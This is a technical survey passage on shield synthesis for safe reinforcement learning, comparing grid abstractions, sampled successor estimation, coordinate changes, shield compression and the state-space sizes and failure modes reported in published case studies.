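Parallel hardware helps because a program can calculate the successors of each cell separately. *dtControl* (2020), a paper on storing controllers as decision trees, cites pFaces, an "acceleration ecosystem" for this kind of synthesis. But each extra variable with 100 intervals multiplies the number of cells by 100, so even a thousand processors working with perfect efficiency would offset fewer than two extra variables.

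*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) helps judge whether a grid is fine enough for systems in which a larger starting value never leads to a smaller result. It solves two versions of the game. One gives a region from which the agent can certainly stay safe, and the other a region that contains every state from which it can. The true winning region lies between them, so the gap shows how much the grid could be restricting the agent unnecessarily. The example is a vehicle with ten inputs on a grid of only 20 × 14 cells.

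### Estimating successors by simulation

UPPAAL is a family of tools for systems that change over time. If clocks are the only continuous variables, UPPAAL Tiga can compute a shield without a grid. UPPAAL Stratego can then learn under this shield. The user first computes a permissive strategy and saves it under a name. A second command makes Stratego find the behaviour that minimises the chosen objective using only the allowed actions, and a third estimates from simulations how often this behaviour breaks the safety rule.

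*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen et al., 2023) applies this process to systems that combine continuous movement with sudden changes. In its main example, an agent must keep a bouncing ball from ever coming to rest. The ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent decides whether to hit the ball, which only works if the ball is at least four metres high.

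Bounces make the successors of a cell hard to calculate. Two balls with nearly the same height and speed can end a step moving in opposite directions, because only one has reached the ground. For more complicated systems, no algorithm can always determine whether one cell is reachable from another.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore use simulation. Their program places a grid of evenly spaced points in each cell, with $n$ points along each dimension, simulates one step from every point, and records where the simulations end. With $k$ dimensions, this takes $n^k$ simulations per cell and action. They either treat a random quantity as an extra dimension or use its worst value, such as the greatest possible loss of speed.

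For the braking car, simulations from the four corners of the cell find only four of the five cells the car can reach. They miss the cell with positions from 9 to 10 metres and speeds from 9 to 10 metres per second, which the car reaches from about 3% of its possible starting states. Simulations from three points per dimension find all five cells.

Sampling can therefore break the safety guarantee, which the boxes in SCOTS preserve. If the program misses a successor, the game leaves out a move that the environment can really make, and the shield may allow an action that leads to a lost state. Some omissions do no harm. For example, if the danger is a wall ahead, the missed cell doesn't matter, because the program has found another successor in which the car is closer to the wall at the same speed. But the program can't identify which omissions are harmless, so the shield is no longer certain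 to be safe.

The table compares sampling with JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to contain every successor. Brorholt and colleagues tested the sampled shields by running a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random.

| Cells | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 2 points per dimension | 2 minutes | violation found |
| 900,000 | 4 points per dimension | 2 minutes | no violation found |
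| 3.6 million | 4 points per dimension | 19 minutes | no violation found |
| 3.6 million | 16 points per dimension | 57 minutes | no violation found |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, longer time steps | 24.5 hours | initial state counted as lost |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, shorter time steps | 41 hours | certain to be safe |

If a million episodes pass without a violation, the violation rate is at most about five per million episodes, with 99% confidence. This bound applies only to the agent tested. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one might rarely challenge the shield. However, an agent that earns its rewards close to the safety limits could find a gap in the shield that random behaviour seldom reaches.

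Sampling more points can leave the solver unable to find a shield. For a voltage converter with a grid of about 310,000 cells, two points per dimension gave a shield that passed all the tests. With three or four points, the solver found no strategy that kept the system safe from the initial state. The first shield existed only because the program had missed some transitions. It probably performed well because the grid was so coarse that it made the system look harder to control than it was. On finer grids, the solver found a shield with two, three or four points.

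The number of dimensions affects computation time more than the number of cells does. The converter's largest grid had 7 million cells and took 79 minutes with four points per dimension. The grid for an oil pump with more variables had only 1.1 million cells but took over five hours.

Agents generally performed better if the shield was active while they learned. In one experiment, a car had to follow another as closely as possible. Its average cost was 39% lower if it learned under the shield than if Brorholt and colleagues added the shield after training and let it choose randomly among the safe actions.

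### Choosing coordinates that suit the system

Many false successors appear because the system doesn't move parallel to the axes of the grid. For example, a point that circles the centre of a round obstacle stays at the same distance from it, so the point never hits the obstacle if it starts outside. On a grid of square cells, however, each cell contains points at different distances from the centre. The environment can use this uncertainty to move the point inwards a little at each step. In one example with a coarse grid, the solver found that every cell was lost.

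In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by describing the point by its angle and distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one. To find the successors of a cell in the new coordinates, their program converts it back to the original coordinates, applies the system's rules for one step, and converts the result to the new coordinates. They prove that this keeps the shield safe if the successor calculation is reliable. Their experiments use sampling, so those shields have only a statistical guarantee.

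For the bouncing ball, they replace the height $p$ with the energy per kilogram,

$$E=9.81\,p+\tfrac12v^2,$$

and keep the velocity $v$ as the second coordinate. The energy is constant while the ball is in the air and changes only when the ball bounces or the agent hits it. Using energy and height instead would not work, because the same energy and height can belong to a rising or a falling ball. With those coordinates, the solver found every cell lost.

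The other two examples are a satellite that has to avoid several obstacles and a cart that has to keep a pole upright. The table shows the number of cells and the size of the shield after conversion to a decision tree.

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Tree nodes before | Tree nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 4,913 | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 940 | 49 |
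| Cart and pole | 900 | 400 | 99 | 32 |

Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids by eye so that the shields looked similar before and after the change of coordinates, and they report that neither was more permissive than the other. The time to compute the satellite's shield fell from 161 seconds to 10. For the ball, they compare 1.3 seconds in the new coordinates with 19 minutes in the old ones. But their 2023 paper gives the 19 minutes for a grid of 3.6 million cells, not 520,000. The same method took just over two minutes on a grid of 900,000 cells, so the real speedup is probably no more than a hundredfold.

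It takes some knowledge of physics to find a quantity such as energy that stays constant. For the cart and pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no suitable quantity and worked from a rough shield instead:

1. They ran only three rounds of the fixed-point computation on a 20 × 20 grid, since further rounds would have left every cell lost.
2. They fitted a curve through the middle of the remaining region.
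3. They replaced the pole's angular velocity with its distance from this curve, which made the region's edges flatter and easier to follow with a grid.

They have not yet turned this into a general method. In all three systems, an agent trained under a shield computed in the new coordinates earned the highest reward.

### UPPAAL Coshy and smaller shields

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes sampled shields available as a single command in UPPAAL. The user states the safety property, lists the relevant variables, and gives a range and a number of cells for each. Coshy also accepts models in which the time between decisions varies or part of the behaviour comes from C code.

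This convenience brings new risks. Coshy can't automatically identify the sources of randomness in a model, so it draws random outcomes from the simulator instead of covering them evenly. It may therefore miss rare outcomes, though the user can make this less likely by having it repeat each simulation. Coshy also assumes that any variable the user leaves out has its initial value, which can make the shield unsafe if the variable matters.

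The user also has to decide what happens when the system leaves the grid. By default, Coshy reports an error. If the user declares everything outside the grid safe, the shield for the ball allows more actions, but the game no longer covers what happens after the ball leaves the grid. The "paradise" state in the original shield construction has the same weakness.

Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so Brorholt and colleagues merge them into larger rectangles with an algorithm called CAAP. It starts with one cell and extends it in one direction at a time. A larger rectangle is acceptable if all its cells allow the same actions, it doesn't overlap a finished rectangle, and what remains of any region it cuts into is still a rectangle. Once the rectangle can't grow further, CAAP starts again with another cell.

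A second program arranges the rectangles in a decision tree. Each inner node compares one variable with a fixed number, and each leaf lists the allowed actions. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the original table. This matters for a shield because an approximate tree might allow a blocked action.

| Model | Synthesis time | Cells | Compression time | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
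| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

Brorholt and colleagues found no violations in 10,000 simulated runs of each shield. The figures for the ball slightly exaggerate the savings, because half of its cells describe a ball that has already stopped. Even without these cells, CAAP shrinks the shield by a factor of more than 200. It doesn't always find the smallest set of rectangles, but running it again on its output can reduce the number further.

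Better coordinates can make compression more effective, because a slanted boundary between two sets of allowed actions becomes a staircase on a grid, and each stair may need its own rectangle. With energy and velocity as coordinates, Coshy computed a 1,300-cell shield for the ball in five seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 rectangles.

### Fitting the shield onto an embedded controller

The computer that calculates a shield can have plenty of memory and can delete the game afterwards, but the finished shield has to run on the device it protects. This may be a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory, most of which is needed for other tasks.

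The ball's 1,430,000 cells need about 360 kilobytes at one bit per cell and action, which is little for a laptop but may be too much for such a chip. The converter's grid of 7 million cells would need 1.75 megabytes for two actions. The example at the start of this section, with 10 billion cells and ten actions, would need 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a workstation but not on a microcontroller.

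A decision tree for the ball's 2,972 rectangles would need around 50 kilobytes at eight bytes per node, or somewhat more if the tree has to split some rectangles. The 79 rectangles in the new coordinates would need little more than one kilobyte. The device would then have to calculate the energy before each lookup, which takes only a few multiplications and additions.

Looking up an action takes longer in a smaller shield than in a plain table, which needs only one memory access. A balanced tree with 3,000 leaves takes about 12 comparisons. A BDD for the ball would take up to 23 tests: 21 for the velocity and height, one for whether the ball has stopped, and one for the action. Both are fast enough for most devices.

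BDDs are often compact, as with the road network, but those for practical controllers can still reach hundreds of megabytes. *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage* (2018) makes them smaller by keeping only one action per state. This works for a controller, but a shield reduced this way would lose the choices that a learning agent needs.

The verified backup program of Zhu and colleagues, described in the section on SAT solvers, needs no grid. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the program is the formula $-12.05\,\eta-5.87\,\omega$, and a polynomial describes the safe region. The device needs to store only a few coefficients, but the polynomial covers a much smaller region than the safety rule permits.

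## How large the published case studies are and where synthesis fails

Researchers have published shields and safety controllers for a game with 602 states and for a road network with $10^{15}$ grid cells. These sizes aren't directly comparable because papers count different things. Carr and colleagues could not compute a shield in 28 hours for a grid world with 401 states, but Pranger and colleagues solved a warehouse game with 186,624 states.

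### What a reported size counts

The hot-water tank from the first section can correctly be given very different sizes, depending on what is counted. Its abstraction has 100 states, and its product game has 602. If the agent could see the valve and the timer but not the water level, the solver would have to work with belief supports, of which there could be up to $6\times(2^{100}-1)$, or about $8\times10^{30}$. Four such tanks have about 130 billion joint states, but a paper that gives each tank its own shield could report only the 600 states of one tank.

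Carr and colleagues count the states of the model before the solver forms belief supports. Their model with 401 states has up to $2^{401}-1$ belief supports. Most of these can never occur, but the agent sees so little that the solver may still have to consider a great many. The shield in the warehouse game doesn't need belief supports because it always knows where the robots are.

Modelling conventions can also change the count without making the problem harder. In the Pac-Man model of Jansen and colleagues, the agents move one after another, and each state records whose turn it is. With $|V|$ positions and $m$ ghosts, the model has

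$$(m+1)\,|V|^{m+1}$$

states. For four ghosts, this is five times the number of ways to place the agents. If everyone moved at once, the model wouldn't need the turn marker, but each state would have more transitions.

The case studies also differ in what their shields guarantee. The warehouse shield looks 14 steps ahead, so computing it takes only 14 rounds of value iteration. The shields of Carr and colleagues must keep the agent safe forever and ensure that it can reach its goal. Shields computed from sampled successors, such as those for the bouncing ball, are backed by statistical evidence instead of a proof.

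### The sizes side by side

The table lists the largest computation of known size in each study, and the failures related to size or precision. The times were measured on different computers.

| Year | Study | Domain | What the size counts | Size | Method | Time | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Gruber and colleagues | Traffic signals, 15 stretches of road | grid cells | $10^{15}$ | BDDs | 4.3 hours | 51 stretches: built but not solved |
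| 2018 | Alshiekh and colleagues | Hot-water tank | product states | 602 | safety game | under 1 second | |
| 2018 | Jansen and colleagues | Pac-Man with four ghosts | model-checking runs | 269,426 | model checking, 10 steps ahead | 5.5 hours | |
| 2021 | Pranger and colleagues | Warehouse robot | game states | 186,624 | value iteration, 14 steps ahead | | |
| 2021 | ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Robots on grid maps | robots | 2 | joint safety game | under 2 minutes | more than 2 robots |
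| 2022 | Melcer and colleagues | Two robots on a grid | shield states | 71,130 | joint safety game | about 5 minutes | |
| 2023 | Brorholt and colleagues | Voltage converter | grid cells | 7 million | sampled successors | 79 minutes | bouncing ball: no usable shield after 24.5 hours |
| 2024 | Brorholt and colleagues | Car platoon | cars | 3, with gaps below 50 m | joint safety game | 78 minutes | 3 cars with gaps below 200 m |
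| 2024 | Brorholt and colleagues | Satellite | grid cells | 176,400 | sampled successors | 161 seconds | circling point: all 16 cells lost |
| 2025 | Carr and colleagues | Partially observed grid worlds | model states | 10,368 whole; 49,235 in parts | SAT solver | 25 minutes; 77 minutes | 401 states as a whole |
| 2025 | Brorholt and colleagues | Bouncing ball | grid cells | 1.43 million | sampled successors | 218 seconds | |
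| 2026 | Anand and colleagues | Robot tasks | game states | 2.2 million | strategy templates | about an hour at the million-state scale | |
| 2026 | Adalat and colleagues | Six small multi-agent tasks | contracts considered | 12,001 | contract games | | |

The road network has by far the largest number in the table, but it is very regular, and its solver never lists the cells one by one. The number is therefore better evidence of how well BDDs suit this network than of what they could do with an arbitrary game of that size.

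The largest entries from 2025 and 2026 are the game graphs of Anand and colleagues, with up to 2.2 million states, and the bouncing ball, with 1.43 million cells. Both are far below the billions of states that the 2025 survey by Könighofer and colleagues mentions.

### The first case studies

The table covers learning agents and ordinary controllers, so it omits the earliest shields, which protected finished hardware designs. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) proposed them for designs too complex to verify. Such a shield monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break a critical property. Computing the shield requires these properties but no model of the design, so the size of the game depends on the number and complexity of the properties, not on the size of the design.

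Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) extended this work in a journal article, also called *Shield Synthesis*, which describes two kinds of shield. After a correction, one is guaranteed to return control to the design within a fixed number of steps, while the other tries to cooperate with the design to return control as soon as possible. The article also covers shields for human operators who plan missions for unmanned aircraft, where the shield has to explain its corrections in simple terms.

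Shielding a learning agent requires a model of its environment as well as the properties, and this model is the second factor of the product game. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this construction in 2018 on two grid worlds, a car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the hot-water tank, using a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Every synthesis time they report is two seconds or less.

In the first grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions on a 9 × 9 grid in a fixed order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The second grid measured 15 × 9 and contained another agent that circled its centre. Its shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues don't give the number of states, but two agents on 135 cells have at most 18,225 pairs of positions. Synthesis times for games this small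 are weak evidence of how the method scales.

These experiments also compared ways for the shield to correct an agent. The agent could name up to three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one, so the agent could learn about several actions in a single step. On the larger grid, only an agent that named three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones found the best path.

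The car experiment shows how much a good abstraction can leave out. The car drove around a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. A model that recorded its position to the nearest pixel and its heading in steps of 7.5 degrees would have about 11 million states. The shield instead received one bit for each of the car's four sides, indicating whether that side was within 60 pixels of a wall, which gives 16 possible inputs. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training.

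In *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's simulator. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score. Alshiekh and colleagues do not report the shield's size or synthesis time.

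The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. Two standard learning algorithms found the best way to save energy both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

None of these experiments came near a computational limit. They were designed to test whether shields help an agent learn, and they provide better evidence about that than about how large a state space synthesis can handle.

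### How much memory a billion states would need

A rough calculation shows when an explicit-state solver would run out of memory. Suppose a game has a billion states with five actions each, and the solver uses 16 bytes per transition, eight for the number of the next state and eight for its probability. The table shows how much memory the transitions alone would need, and the largest model of this kind that would fit in the 32 gigabytes of memory on the computer that Carr and colleagues used.

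| Successors per action | Transitions | Memory | Largest model in 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 80 GB | 400 million states |
| 10 | 50 billion | 800 GB | 40 million states |

The number of successor states per action matters as much as the total number of states. Each action has one successor if a robot always moves as intended, but slippery wheels and a few moving neighbours can easily raise that to ten.

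Real programs need more memory than this, because they also store a description of each state and often a second list of transitions for working backwards. In tests by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the explicit version of PRISM-games exceeded its 16-gigabyte memory limit on a game with 14.6 million states. That is more than 1,000 bytes per state, compared with 800 in the lower row of the table.

The finished shield is much smaller than the game, so a computer may have enough memory to store a shield but not to compute it. For a billion states with five actions each, a shield with one bit per state and action takes 625 megabytes, while a table of risks with eight bytes per entry takes 40 gigabytes.

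By this estimate, memory for the transitions did not limit the studies in the table that solved small explicit games. Even with five actions and ten successors per action, the largest warehouse game would need about 150 megabytes. The grid world with 401 states has four actions with at most two successors each, so its transitions need about 50 kilobytes. Its shield is hard to compute because of the belief supports, so more memory for the model would not help.

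### Where synthesis fails

Shield synthesis sometimes fails before any program runs because nobody has written a suitable model. Pranger and Könighofer call writing the model "a formidable challenge" even with TempestPy, since many people in reinforcement learning don't know the modelling language. It is also easy to make mistakes in a model, as Melcer and colleagues found with their faulty abstractions for two agents. Tables of model sizes leave out models that nobody managed to write, so such failures are probably more common than the literature suggests.

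Building the game can also fail. For their largest *Evade* model, Carr and colleagues could not count the states within the time limit. Jansen and colleagues avoided this kind of failure by leaving the dots out of their Pac-Man model. They write that model checking a game with all its rewards works only for very small applications.

The unfinished shield computation for the three-car platoon may also have been stopped while building the game. Brorholt and colleagues report what share of the computation was complete when they stopped it, but not which step it had reached. A percentage is easier to give for the building step, because the number of state-action pairs to process is known in advance, while the number of rounds needed to solve the game is not.

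With partial observation, the solver must also handle belief supports, and Carr and colleagues note that computing a shield is then EXPTIME-complete. In their results for *Intercept*, roughly doubling the model from 4,705 to 9,690 states made the computation take 16 times as long. If the time kept growing at this rate, the next model, with 49,235 states, would take about 11 days, roughly ten times the time limit.

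A game can also be easy to build but too hard to solve. Gruber and colleagues built the game for their largest road network but did not solve it. In the 2018 synthesis competition, 24 of the 234 benchmarks were not solved by any single-core tool. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that synthesis failed when they added a third robot.

Sometimes the solver finishes without finding a shield. This can happen because the grid is too coarse, as in the circling-point example of Brorholt and colleagues, or because the successor calculation is too imprecise, as in the 24.5-hour computation for the bouncing ball.

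Synthesis can also fail because no shield of the requested kind exists. Adalat and colleagues found that independent shields don't exist for three of their six tasks. In their warehouse, a robot without a load must not block one that is carrying a requested shelf. Whether it blocks the other robot depends on the moves both make in the same step, and sometimes no move by the unloaded robot is safe against every move by the loaded one. A faster computer can't change this result, so the designer has to let the robots rely on each other's commitments or relax the rule.

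Storing the finished shield rarely fails in these studies, since the same computers calculated and ran the shields. Storage matters more when a shield has to fit on a small device or into a circuit. In the 2014 synthesis competition, for example, tools could decide who wins the obstacle game on much larger grids than they could produce controller circuits for.

### Why the results are hard to compare

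The time limit partly determines which models count as solvable. Carr and colleagues allowed 100,000 seconds, Brorholt and colleagues stopped synthesis for the platoon after 12 hours, and the synthesis competitions of 2016 and 2018 allowed one hour. With a one-hour limit, the largest *Obstacle* model that Carr and colleagues solved as a whole would have had 101 states instead of 257, and two of the five models that became solvable through splitting would have counted as failures. Synthesis for the platoon would have failed under any of these limits.

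Published case studies use few test problems, and many of these are grid worlds. Carr and colleagues tested 16 models from four families, Brorholt and colleagues tested two multi-agent systems, and Adalat and colleagues tested one standard version of each of their six tasks. Grid worlds have a regular structure and few actions, so the results may not carry over to systems such as robot arms or power grids. In the synthesis competitions, which used more than 200 benchmarks, the best tool differed from one benchmark family to another, and a test with two or four families can easily miss such differences.

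Researchers have rarely run different shield tools on the same game, partly because few are available. As far as Pranger and Könighofer know, Tempest is the only available tool that synthesises shields for probabilistic environments. When Pranger and colleagues tried to use PRISM-games to compute a controller with the best long-run performance in the warehouse, it stopped with an error, so there was no running time to compare.

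They did compare the two tools on safe controllers for the warehouse, where Tempest was faster. They also compared Tempest with an earlier program by Avni and colleagues, on a shield that overrides a traffic-light controller when too many cars are waiting. This shield balances the number of waiting cars against a penalty for interfering, and the game grows as the model allows more waiting cars per road. Tempest was faster by orders of magnitude. However, three of Tempest's four authors had also worked on the earlier program, and this shield enforces good performance instead of safety. Carr and colleagues ran the same tool with and without splitting, which tests splitting fairly but doesn't show how another solver would have performed.

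Many studies also stop before synthesis fails. The warehouse experiment ends at 20 rows of shelves, and its synthesis times appear only in a plot. It does not show whether Tempest would reach its limit at a million states or a hundred million. Adalat and colleagues report how many contracts their search considered and accepted, but not how many of the others were too weak to imply the safety rule and how many the agents could not have kept. Only the second number would show how often the game itself rules out a contract. They also omit the size of the product games. Carr and colleagues give the most useful record of the limits because they enlarged the model in each of their four families until the computation for the whole model timed out.
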